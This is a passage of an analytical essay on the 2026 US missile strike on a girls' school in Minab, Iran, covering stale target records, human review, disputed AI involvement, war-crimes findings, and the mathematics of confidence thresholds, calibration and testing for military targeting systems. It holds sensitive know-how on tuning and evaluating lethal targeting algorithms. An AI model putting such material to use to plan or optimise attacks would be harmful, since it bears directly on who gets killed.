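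Accounts differ on why planners chose the site. The former military leaders whom Albergotti interviewed think the base was a "deliberate" target, meaning one selected in advance. It probably came from a list that the United States has built up over decades, which US Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded instead that US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both could be true if planners moved an old entry up the list because of a fresh report about the commander. But such a report goes out of date within hours, so it would have given planners a reason to hurry that a fixed base would not.

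Human reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti's sources. If they notice something odd, they can ask for a computer-vision program to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly how long the reviewers looked at the school, which images they had, or whether they asked for a comparison.

US officials said the air strikes on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International (2026). Other accounts put the first missile at about 11:20. According to Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), three missiles struck in quick succession while between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact," according to the Associated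 Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). If so, the error came before the launch, and the school was not hit by a stray missile or damaged in an attack on the base next door.

The missile was almost certainly American. An Associated Press investigation found that at least one US missile hit the school. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the United States was the only country firing Tomahawks in the war. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on May 19 that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

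### The number of dead

Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead. Shalev reports the prosecutor's breakdown as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. These add up to 155, and the remaining victim is apparently an unborn child. Shalev also cites a count by independent investigators of 157 dead, including 123 children. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News story carried by Global Issues, gives the mission's figures as more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children. Reuters attributes nearly identical numbers to the Iranian authorities, so the mission's count may not be independent of theirs.

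Other sources give higher totals. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, Orenstein at least 165, and the New Lines Institute's *The Legal Implications of Targeting a Girls’ Elementary School in Iran* at least 175. Khaama Press gives 268 dead children, which is far above every other figure and may be a misprint for 168. Iran's internet shutdown made checking harder and prevented Amnesty International from speaking directly to witnesses or the victims' families.

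### The dispute over AI's part

Many critics blamed AI within days of the strike. They already knew that US forces had used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Claude's developer, Anthropic. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how extensively US forces had used AI in the Iran strikes.

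Albergotti's sources instead blame human analysts, who they say missed changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They say military AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab had a fixed and known location. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

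Much of this account describes how the United States usually selects targets, not how it selected this one. The base "would have been" a deliberate target, and reviewers "would have" looked at it again. The claim that AI would have caught the error also depends on a person suspecting something first. In the procedure Albergotti describes, the image comparison program, which is best suited to finding a new wall, runs only after a human notices an anomaly. A language model that summarized the old target file would have repeated the mistake.

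A competing explanation is that an AI-supported process produced targets faster than people could check them, which the pace of the campaign makes plausible. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review," though he was talking about the future. There is no public evidence that software proposed or ranked the school, and the reported findings of both inquiries concern old intelligence and poor verification.

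The timing counts against one version of this reading. A target hit within two hours of the first strikes had presumably entered the plan before the war, so reviewers probably had longer than the few minutes between finding a target and firing at it. But software can also rush reviewers at the planning stage, by helping planners assemble a list so long that there is little time to check each entry. In that case, the error would have come from the old database, and reviewers would have missed it because they had too many targets to check.

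The Pentagon's files could show how much each factor contributed. The target's history would show when the base entered the list, when someone last compared the entry with new images, and whether a planner or Maven proposed it for the first day. Review logs would show how many targets each reviewer handled and what evidence they saw. More time would not have helped if reviewers spent half an hour on the site with only the old record, but pace would be the better explanation if they had a current image and only seconds to look at it. The date of the intelligence about the commander also matters, because a report that arrived on the last night could have displaced the normal checks.

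Comparing targets across the campaign would give stronger evidence than any single file. Investigators could take all the targets struck in the first days and compare the error rate among those from the old list with the rate among those that software proposed. They could also check whether mistakes became more common as each reviewer's workload grew. Even if no algorithm chose the school, the pace of the force's work could still have contributed to the mistake.

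### Where the failures lay

Kuntz's classification divides errors among training data, algorithms and users. The table applies it to Minab and adds the organization as a fourth source.

| Failure | Source | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The record still listed the school as a military site | Stored data, and the organization that had to maintain them | Unnamed officials, through press reports; the UN mission also found that US forces had not updated their intelligence |
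| Analysts missed the new wall and the public listings | Users | The wall and the listings are documented; the analysts' part rests on former officials and unnamed sources |
| Reviewers did not stop the strike | Users, or the organization if it gave them too little time or evidence | The outcome is certain; how they reviewed the target is unknown |
| An old entry became a strike without enough fresh verification | Organization | Finding of the UN mission, which had no reply from Washington |
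| Software passed on or ranked the wrong entry | None in the algorithm, if it handled the entry correctly | Unknown whether this happened |

The last row falls outside the three-part version, as out-of-date entries generally do. If Maven displayed the base exactly as the database described it, it would have passed tests of its accuracy. Even a reviewer free of automation bias might have approved the strike after comparing the screen with the database, since both contained the same error. A force could adopt the predictive tools that Kuntz wants and still attack a school because of an old record.

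Old records become more dangerous with time even if every entry was right at first. Suppose that 1 percent of the military sites on a list turn civilian each year and nobody updates the entries. The share of wrong entries after t years is then

1 − 0.99^t

which is 1 percent after one year and almost 10 percent after ten. On a list of 2,000 sites, about 20 entries would be wrong after one year and about 190 after ten. The 1 percent is invented, and the true rate probably varies a great deal between, say, missile silos and office buildings. But the calculation shows why a list compiled over decades needs a date of last verification for every entry. Without one, a reviewer can't distinguish a fact from last month from one that is ten years old.

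Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had machine learning. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US said that planners had misidentified the building and that the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its former address. China did not accept this account. AI can make the problem worse because it lets a force work through its target list faster, including any wrong entries. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

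### Legal assessments and the US response

In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026), the lawyers Amann and Dannenbaum weigh the available evidence on whether the strike broke the law of war. They address the separate question of US accountability in a second article, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026).

The strongest case for a violation concerns precautions. In March Human Rights Watch said the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. The school was at a fixed site, had been in use for years, and was mentioned in public sources. If planners chose the base from a list compiled before the war, they can hardly argue that they had no time to check. The rule that a school counts as civilian in case of doubt may have given little protection here, because someone reading a record that describes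 a building as part of a base has no reason to doubt that it is military.

The UN mission went further in September 2026, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found no evidence of military use of the school, which it called "clearly identifiable." It concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence, because US forces were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and attacked anyway.

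Under Additional Protocol I, "indiscriminate" attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective. The school was not one, so the term can apply even though a precise missile hit the building its operators had aimed at. The United States could answer that its planners believed they were attacking a base. Much therefore depends on the mission's claim that they knew of the risk. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have argued its conclusion more convincingly.

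Proof of that knowledge would probably have to come from American files. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev, so it had to infer what US forces knew. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Even with the files, a prosecutor would face a legal dispute over whether recklessness is enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

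It may also be hard to find one person who had that knowledge. The people who maintained the list may have known that many entries were old, while the reviewer who approved the strike saw only a target that looked current. An organization can run a serious risk that no single official is fully aware of. That would make individual guilt harder to prove, but the state would still be responsible for failing to take feasible precautions.

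The US government has said little in reply. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school, which does not address a charge of recklessness. The State Department did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the mission's findings, and by mid-September the administration had not directly accepted responsibility. Iranian state media reported that the United States formally left the UN Human Rights Council, which had created the mission, a day after the findings appeared (PressTV's *US withdraws from UN Human Rights Council* (2026)). Even if that is right, the timing doesn't show that the United States left because of the findings.

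By March, US military investigators had provisionally concluded that American forces were probably responsible. Officials knew this within hours of the strike, according to PressTV's account of the inquiry. The Pentagon began a further investigation that month and interviewed service members involved in the attack, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after November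 3 at the earliest. That date passed, apparently without a release.

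## How sure a system must be before an attack

A reviewer who reads in a database that a building belongs to a naval base, as apparently happened at Minab, has little reason to doubt it. A recognition model gives more warning of a possible error because it attaches a score to each output. A force can ignore every output below a chosen score, called a confidence threshold. The right threshold depends on how often the system errs at each setting and how common real targets are where it operates. It also depends on how much doubt the law of war allows an attacker, which lawyers still dispute.

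### Four ways to count errors

Suppose a model examines vehicles and flags those it classifies as military. A flagged military vehicle is a true positive (TP), and a flagged civilian vehicle is a false positive (FP). An unflagged military vehicle is a false negative (FN), and an unflagged civilian vehicle is a true negative (TN).

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of the military vehicles that the model flags |
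| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of the civilian vehicles that it flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of the flagged vehicles that really are military |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Share of all vehicles that it sorts correctly |

An officer deciding about a flagged vehicle needs to know the system's precision. But precision depends on how many vehicles of each kind are present, so a figure from a test range may not apply elsewhere.

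The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) first defines the "rate of false positives" as the share of non-targets that a system classifies as targets, but later gives the rate as 1 in 100 when a flagged person has a 99 percent chance of being a target. That second figure is the share of flags that are wrong.

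A model can detect most military vehicles and still be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are military, a model with 90 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false-positive rate will flag 90 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged vehicles are military, a precision of about 15 percent. Even if a reviewer caught 70 percent of the false alarms, about 150 civilian vehicles would stay on the list, more than the number of military ones.

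If 5,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are military, the same model flags 4,500 of them and 250 civilian vehicles, which raises its precision to 95 percent. However, its accuracy falls from 95 percent in the first scene to 92.5 percent in the second. A program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate in the first scene.

The share of real targets among everything a system examines is called the base rate. Its effect is easiest to see in odds:

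odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

Here a flag multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, a probability of about 15 percent, and odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, about 95 percent.

Base rates are especially low when a system searches a whole population. Lavender reportedly rated most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents. With a false-positive rate of only 1 percent, it would have marked roughly 23,000 civilians as militants. Officers said that about one in ten identifications was wrong. They presumably meant that about one in ten flagged people was not a militant, because a false-positive rate of 10 percent would have meant more than 200,000 wrongly flagged civilians.

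### Raising the threshold

With a higher threshold, the model flags fewer vehicles of both kinds. Suppose the higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate to 0.5 percent and sensitivity to 70 percent.

| Military vehicles among 10,000 | Setting | Real targets flagged | Targets missed | Civilian vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Normal | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | Strict | 70 | 30 | about 50 | about 59% |
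| 5,000 | Normal | 4,500 | 500 | 250 | 95% |
| 5,000 | Strict | 3,500 | 1,500 | 25 | 99% |

In the first scene, the strict setting removes about 445 false flags but misses 20 more targets, which is about 22 false flags removed for each additional miss. In the second, it removes 225 false flags but misses 1,000 more targets. A commander might accept the first trade but hesitate over the second, even though the setting is the same.

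At the strict setting, four in ten flags in the first scene are still wrong. To reach 95 percent precision in that scene without losing more sensitivity, the model could flag only about 4 of every 10,000 civilian vehicles. It may be easier to get separate evidence about each flagged vehicle than to build a model that accurate.

The trade-off is harsher when targets try to blend in. Wolf imagines a system that looks for ten features associated with militants. Each feature alone is weak evidence, but a person with all ten might have a 90 percent chance of being a militant, and a person with nine a 75 or 80 percent chance. In another of Wolf's examples, 99 percent of people who show every feature are militants, but only half of all militants show every feature. A system that requires a full match would miss the other half, while accepting partial matches would find more militants but also flag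 more civilians.

Kuntz wants the required confidence to be "dialable," so that commanders can adjust it. Each algorithm would come with a standard level. Policymakers and commanders would demand a higher level where civilians might be mixed in with military personnel, and could accept a lower but still robust one where they were confident that everyone and everything present was military. In her example, a commander whose system is operating against an isolated military base learns that schoolchildren are visiting, and may need to raise the threshold.

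The arithmetic supports her, because the visit lowers the share of people on the base who are military and so makes each flag more likely to be wrong than it was the day before. But a higher threshold protects only against mistaken identity, not against harm to pupils standing next to a correctly identified missile launcher.

A commander who is short of targets could also lower the confidence threshold. Kuntz would let commanders on the scene adjust it only in specified circumstances. She also wants the secretary of defense to approve, before an operation begins, rules of engagement that authorize any sensitive use of an algorithm. If those rules included the permitted range of thresholds, investigators could later see who had accepted which level of error.

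### What a score of 90 percent has to mean

Kuntz's dial works only if the numbers on it are true. A model is calibrated if, among all the objects to which it gives a certain score, the share of real targets equals that score:

P(target | score = c) = c, for every score c between 0 and 1

Developers check calibration with labeled images that they did not use for training. They group the outputs by score and compare each group's average score with the share that were really targets. If 400 vehicles have an average score of 0.90 but only 300 are military, the true share is 75 percent and the model is overconfident. Developers usually summarize the results as the average gap across groups, weighted by group size. This average can hide a large gap among the highest scores, which matter most for an attack.

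Developers often correct a model's confidence scores by adjusting its temperature, the same setting that controls how varied a language model's answers are. They choose the value that makes the scores best fit the labeled images. The scores then better reflect how likely the model is to be right, but its first choice for each image stays the same, so it makes as many wrong identifications as before.

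A calibrated score is also more informative about an individual vehicle than precision, which is an average over everything the model flagged. With a precision of 95 percent, most of the flagged vehicles may have scored above 99 percent while a few barely passed a threshold of 60 percent. An officer should not treat one of those few as 95 percent certain.

Calibration on one mix of vehicles doesn't carry over to another. Suppose developers calibrate a model on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, and it is then used in a city where one vehicle in 100 is military. On the original mix, a score of 99 percent meant odds of 99 to 1 that a vehicle was military. In the city, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, to 1 to 1. A commander who set the threshold for attack at 99 percent would therefore attack some vehicles that were as likely to be civilian as military. To be 95 percent certain,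 the commander would need a threshold of about 99.95 percent, and telling such high scores apart reliably takes a great deal of test data.

Software could make this correction automatically if someone supplied the local base rate, but that rate is itself an intelligence estimate. If planners assume that one vehicle in 100 is military when the true figure is one in 1,000, a vehicle with a corrected score of 95 percent has only about a 65 percent chance of being military. Changes in season, sensor or viewing angle can also ruin calibration, as the Air Force trial suggests.

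A system's scores may rank people in a useful order without being probabilities. Wolf reads Lavender's reported rating from 1 to 100 as the probability that a resident was a militant, which matches what +972's sources said, but someone rated 80 might have an 80 percent chance of being a militant or an 8 percent chance. The signs behind a rating can also stop distinguishing militants from civilians. Frequent changes of phone number reportedly counted as one sign of membership in an armed group. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* points out that civilians in Gaza often changed numbers because they had lost their phones or service through military operations. If 40 percent of militants and 4 percent of civilians change numbers often, the sign multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by ten. If the war raises the civilian figure to 40 percent, the sign no longer changes the odds.

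### How much doubt the law allows

Additional Protocol I doesn't define how much doubt obliges an attacker to treat a person as a civilian. *Uncertainty in the law of targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes two proposals that the drafters considered in the 1970s but did not adopt. Australia proposed that a person should count as a civilian until someone had established otherwise. Belgium and Britain proposed that the presumption should last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

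States have never fought as if any doubt ruled out an attack, and hardly any attack would be lawful if it did. But there is wide agreement that speculation is not enough. States and scholars have proposed various standards between certainty and speculation.

| Who | Certainty required | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| British military manual | Only "substantial doubt" rules out an attack | The safety of the attacker's troops and the military situation |
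| US ground forces in Iraq and Afghanistan | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is legitimate | Rules of engagement, which may demand more than the law does |
| US counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, 2013 | "Near certainty" about the target and that no noncombatants will be harmed | A policy decision |
| Geoffrey Corn, law professor | From reasonable suspicion for military equipment up to a preponderance of evidence for civilians who join the fighting | The type of target and the setting |
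| Adil Haque, law professor | At least a reasonable belief | The danger of sparing a real target; the smaller it is, the more certainty is needed |
| Schmitt and Schauss | No fixed level | The value of the target compared with the harm of a mistake |

The usual test in courts and military manuals is what a reasonable attacker would have done. Schmitt's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) cites the Galić judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which forbids attacking a person if the attacker could not reasonably believe, in the circumstances and with the information available, that the person is a combatant. The Pentagon's manual takes a similar approach. Even with the presumption of civilian status added in 2023, it allows commanders to attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith on the available information and take feasible precautions. What is reasonable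 may depend on the time available, the danger to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

Some military lawyers opposed even that presumption. A second post in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series explains why earlier editions of the manual rejected it, citing an objection that it demanded "a degree of certainty of an attacker that seldom exists in combat." Schmitt thinks proper training can limit the risk of excessive caution.

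Schmitt and Schauss express their own view as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, an attack is justified, as far as identification goes, if

A · p · k · n > H · (1 − p) · k

Here p is the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, and k is the probability that the attack will kill or destroy it. A is the value of the effect the attacker wants, n is how far the target's destruction would bring about that effect, and H is the harm if the target turns out to be civilian. For people, k is usually the same on both sides and cancels out. (For buildings it may differ, because a house that an attacker mistakes for a bunker is easier to destroy.) Rearranging gives the certainty required:

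p > H / (H + n · A)

If n is 1 and the two values are equal, p must exceed 50 percent. If a mistake would be nine times as bad as success would be good, p must exceed 90 percent. But if an enemy commander's death were worth nine times the harm of a mistake, p would only have to exceed 10 percent. If the enemy could quickly replace the commander, so that n was only 0.1, that threshold would rise to 53 percent.

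Taken literally, the formula could permit an attack on someone who is very probably a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying it mechanically, since nobody can calculate the value of an attack's effect. Haque's minimum is a better safeguard because the evidence must clearly favor the conclusion that the person is a lawful target, however valuable that target would be. Haque also argues that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone who may kill another innocent person, so he raises the required certainty steeply as the target's importance falls.

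### When a mistake is honest and reasonable

Many lawyers accept that an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake of fact does not violate the rule of distinction. Some scholars would hold states responsible for serious violations no matter how careful they were, but states have not adopted that approach.

Suppose an officer orders an attack on a vehicle that a model scored at 95 percent, and it turns out to be a bakery van. The officer honestly believed it was military. Whether that belief was reasonable depends on the grounds for trusting the score. If the force knew that only 15 percent of the model's flags in that city were correct, and the officer had no other evidence, the belief was not reasonable. If the force never tried to find out, the belief was hardly more reasonable. Wolf considers measuring the error rate itself a possible precaution, and the first one to take, because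 without it nobody can judge which other precautions are worthwhile. For example, halving the share of wrong flags from 20 to 10 percent prevents 100 errors per 1,000 flags, whereas halving it from 1 to 0.5 percent prevents five. A costly improvement may be legally required in the first case but not in the second.

A commander who approves 1,000 attacks, each with a true 95 percent chance of having the right target, should expect about 50 to hit the wrong one. Each attack may rest on a reasonable belief, because nobody can tell in advance which 50 are wrong, but whoever set the threshold could predict the approximate total. The Galić test is applied to one attack at a time, so it is poorly suited to predictable errors across many attacks. Wolf's reading of Article 57 is better suited to them, because it extends the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets to the choice of threshold,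 which is made before any particular attack. If the errors follow a pattern, such as attacks on ambulances at night, the force can no longer treat the next one as an honest mistake.

Just Security argues that people should stop saying the machine got it wrong. Barring hacking or a technical malfunction, a computer's output follows from its code and data, and only people can apply or break the law. This is legally correct and keeps responsibility with people. Engineers still need to count wrong outputs, because officers can't judge whether it is reasonable to rely on a system unless someone has measured how often its outputs are wrong.

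### Whether to put the required certainty in numbers

Schmitt and Schauss object to treating certainty as a fixed threshold that an attacker must meet. They argue that commanders don't decide that way, and that a fixed threshold can't reflect the difference between a headquarters and a lone fighter, or between an attack that can wait and one that can't. They find the American term "positive identification" unfortunate because it suggests such a threshold.

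Software still needs a numerical threshold. If commanders and lawyers don't choose it, an engineer will, perhaps by keeping the setting that gave the best test score. That setting may give equal weight to missing a tank and wrongly flagging an ambulance. A stated number also lets officers compare systems and investigators check whether a unit followed its own rules. The case against one fixed number still allows a force to set a different numerical minimum for each kind of target and situation, much as Corn's tiers do in words.

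A more serious objection is that two equal probabilities can rest on very different evidence. If 95 percent of the vehicles on a road are military, an attacker who picks one at random will be right 95 percent of the time, but few people would call that a reasonable way to choose a target. Haque's standard explains why, since it requires evidence that favors the conclusion and is also weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. A score can show how far the evidence favors a conclusion, but not whether that evidence comes from one blurred picture or several good sources.

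A confidence score can also measure the wrong thing. A 99 percent score that a building is a warehouse doesn't make the warehouse a lawful target. Wolf similarly distinguishes features that make a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from features that only tend to go with that status, such as a uniform or a pattern of phone use. A high score based on the second kind of feature is only as reliable as the link between the feature and the status.

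These objections suggest using a threshold only as a minimum. An officer would stop the attack if the score fell below it, and otherwise go on to the remaining questions. But busy officers may come to treat a score above the minimum as permission to attack.

### Comparison with human error

Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on how often people would be wrong without the system. Wolf treats the choice between human and AI classification as a possible precaution. If analysts working without AI misidentify fewer civilians but take longer, a force has to weigh the lives saved against the military disadvantage of delay. Wolf adds that AI is not necessarily the less accurate method. If it misidentified fewer civilians with similar drawbacks, the same reasoning would favor using it.

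Good figures on human error in real targeting are scarce. In the US Army's test, the AI was far less precise than the analysts but still improved their work, so the more useful comparison is often between people who use the system and people who don't.

Human analysts and the model must be compared on the same scenes, because the share of real targets in a scene affects the precision of both. Analysts who examine vehicles near a known headquarters will seem more precise than a model that searches a whole city. The comparison must also include missed targets, since anyone can avoid false alarms by flagging almost nothing.

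A system with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes if it produces more targets. If analysts identify 500 targets and 10 percent are wrong, they make 50 mistakes. If a faster system identifies 2,000 and 5 percent are wrong, it makes 100. It also finds 1,900 real targets instead of 450, which may shorten the war or make it more destructive, so the error rate alone isn't enough to judge which outcome is better for civilians.

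The law tolerates some human error partly because soldiers may have to act to protect themselves. The British manual mentions the safety of troops, and the Pentagon's mentions risks to friendly forces. A drone has no crew on board to protect, so it can often wait for a better view. This is a reason to require more certainty from a drone than from a soldier, unless the suspected target is about to fire on someone else. Some would still hold machines and people to the same standard, because a mistaken attack does the same harm whichever of them misidentified the target.

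Just Security goes further and argues that even a system that is right 99.9 percent of the time is not good enough if the military can't explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases. In a campaign of 13,000 targets, as in Iran, there would be 13 such cases. Few human targeting staffs could promise so few mistakes, so this standard is too strict as a limit on errors, but it is more convincing as a demand for accountability. An analyst who misidentifies a target can describe what they saw and why they believed it, and an investigator can judge whether the belief was reasonable. The investigator can't make that judgment from an accuracy score of 99.9 percent, because the score doesn't include the reasons for a decision.

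## Testing before use and predicting accuracy elsewhere

An accuracy of 99.9 percent would also be hard to prove. Testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials. Careful test design and simulation can help testers learn more from a limited number of trials, but they can't cover conditions that nobody thought to include. Both also require skilled staff, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut most of the civilian posts in the office that oversees its operational tests.

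### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system makes an error with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without an error is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent, a run of 299 trials will be free of errors slightly less than 5 percent of the time. Testers who see 299 clean trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, because a system with a higher rate would pass such a test less than one time in 20. In general, the highest error rate that fits n clean trials at this level of confidence is

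1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Testers need more trials if the system makes any mistakes.

| Errors seen | Trials needed to support a rate below 1 percent | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |

Requiring a perfect score means rejecting many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, would complete 299 trials without an error only 22 percent of the time. If it failed, its developers would want to adjust it and try again, but repeated attempts also help bad systems. A system with a true error rate of 1 percent has a more than one in five chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even if the adjustments don't improve it. Testers should therefore report every attempt and use new trials each time.

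The trials must also include enough cases where the error in question could occur. In a city where one vehicle in 100 is military, a model with 95 percent precision can wrongly flag no more than about 4 in 10,000 civilian vehicles. To support that figure, testers would have to show the model about 7,500 different civilian vehicles, in addition to any tanks, without one false flag.

Nor are 3,000 frames of video 3,000 independent trials, because neighboring frames are nearly identical. A rough rule for the number of independent trials that a set of images is worth is

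n / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

Here n is the number of images, m is the number from each flight, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same flight. If 30 flights each supply 100 images and ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 59 independent trials. If the system makes no errors on them, the results support an error rate below about 5 percent, not the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent trials would support.

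### From the test range to another battlefield

An overall error rate can hide a condition that testers hardly sampled. If only 30 of 299 clean trials took place in a city, the evidence for cities supports an error rate below about 10 percent. Testers can predict performance in a new operation more reliably if they measure each condition separately and then weight the results:

predicted error rate = w₁ · e₁ + w₂ · e₂ + … + w_k · e_k

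Each e is the measured error rate in one condition, and each w is the share of the operation expected to take place in that condition. Suppose a system is wrong 1 percent of the time in open country, 4 percent in villages and 15 percent in cities. If 70 percent of the tests were in open country, 20 percent in villages and 10 percent in cities, the overall error rate in testing is 3 percent. For an operation expected to be 10 percent in open country, 20 percent in villages and 70 percent in cities, the predicted rate is 11.4 percent.

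The weights are intelligence estimates and may be wrong. The method also can't predict accuracy in conditions that nobody tested. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not perform well over Russia or Germany, where the landscape is very different. Reweighting the Houston results would not show how much worse the model would perform there.

### Getting more from limited tests

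A designed experiment begins with a list of conditions that might matter. Four kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three sensors and four enemy behaviors make 192 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 57,600 trials. Testers can reduce this to 4,800 trials by choosing 16 combinations in which every pair of conditions, such as snow with camouflage netting, occurs at least once. The results show which conditions raise the error rate and suggest which pairs to test further. A designed experiment could have separated the effects of the sensor and the viewing angle in the Air Force trial, where both changed at once. But a 16-combination design can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, and no design can measure the effect of a condition missing from the list.

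Coverage measures show how much of such a list has been tested. The 16 combinations cover 100 percent of the pairs but only 8 percent of the full combinations, so a coverage figure means little unless testers state what they counted. Some developers also measure how many of a neural network's internal units the test images activate. High coverage shows that the tests were varied, but the system may still have done badly in them. One easy image may be enough to count a condition as covered.

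In a stress test, testers make conditions steadily worse, for example by adding fog, until accuracy falls below an acceptable level. A commander can use the results to see roughly where the system's limits lie. A red team, a group that plays the enemy, tries to deceive the system with decoys, camouflage or altered data. Because the team looks for the hardest cases, it produces a list of weaknesses rather than an error rate. If it succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, the system won't necessarily fail 30 percent of the time in battle. A team that never succeeds may have faced a strong system, or may have had too little time or skill.

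Simulation allows testers to run thousands of situations that would be expensive or dangerous to stage. They supply models of the terrain, the sensor, the weapon and the enemy, and the computer estimates how often the system errs. But any mistake in those models affects every run, so more runs don't reduce it. The limit follows from a simple inequality:

real error rate ≤ simulated error rate + rate at which simulation and reality disagree

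Suppose testers stage 100 situations both in the field and in the simulator, and the results always agree. By the 3/n rule, this supports a claim that the rate of disagreement is below about 3 percent. Even a million error-free simulated runs could not then support a claim that the real error rate is much below 3 percent. Developers can lower this limit with more field trials, but simulation was supposed to reduce the need for them.

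A separate program can check whether an input is unfamiliar. Before a classifier scores an image x, it converts the image into a list of numbers, f(x). Developers compute the average list μ_k for each class in the training data and flag an image if it is far from all of them:

smallest distance between f(x) and any μ_k > t

The system can then refuse to classify that image and pass it to a person. If developers set the limit t so that 5 percent of familiar images exceed it, 10,000 ordinary vehicles will produce 500 unnecessary alerts. A higher limit reduces the alerts but misses more unfamiliar objects. The check also fails when an unfamiliar situation looks familiar, as when an ally drives Russian tanks. Developers can test the check only on unfamiliar objects they have thought of.

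A model needs new tests after each update, but testers can save effort by running the old and new versions on the same images and studying the cases where their answers differ. Suppose both versions make 300 errors on 10,000 images, but 150 of the new version's errors are on images that the old version got right. The overall error rate is the same, but those 150 errors could all involve ambulances. The same test images also become less useful over time, because developers adapt the model to them. A force that updates a model every month and wants 299 error-free trials on new images each time needs almost 3,600 such trials a year.

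### Wargames in which the enemy adapts

Kuntz wants quantitative tools for three purposes. The first is to assess accuracy in the field, for which recent trials in the same area are the best evidence. The second is to assess robustness for command centers. The third is to run wargames with measured results, which would show people who develop new ways of fighting how a system performs against an enemy who reacts to it.

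The reaction can reverse the result of an ordinary test. Suppose two systems try to find and destroy missile launchers, and umpires record the share of each system's shots that hit a real launcher.

| | Enemy behaves as in past exercises | Enemy adds camouflage | Enemy uses decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| System B | 85% | 75% | 70% |

A test on recorded exercises would favor system A. But an enemy who is free to choose will use decoys, and system B does much better against them. A useful test would compare how each system performs against the enemy's best available response, though an enemy may lack the money or time to make enough decoys.

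Kuntz's account of Israel's Iron Dome shows why a wargame should record how many interceptors remain and how performance changes as the number of targets grows, as well as hits. Iron Dome has reportedly stopped 90 percent of the missiles fired at the areas it covers, but those attacks were limited, and a large enough salvo would overwhelm any defense. Each interceptor costs an estimated $40,000 to $60,000, and in one exchange with Hezbollah the defense cost ten times as much as the attack. An enemy could respond by firing more missiles instead of better ones.

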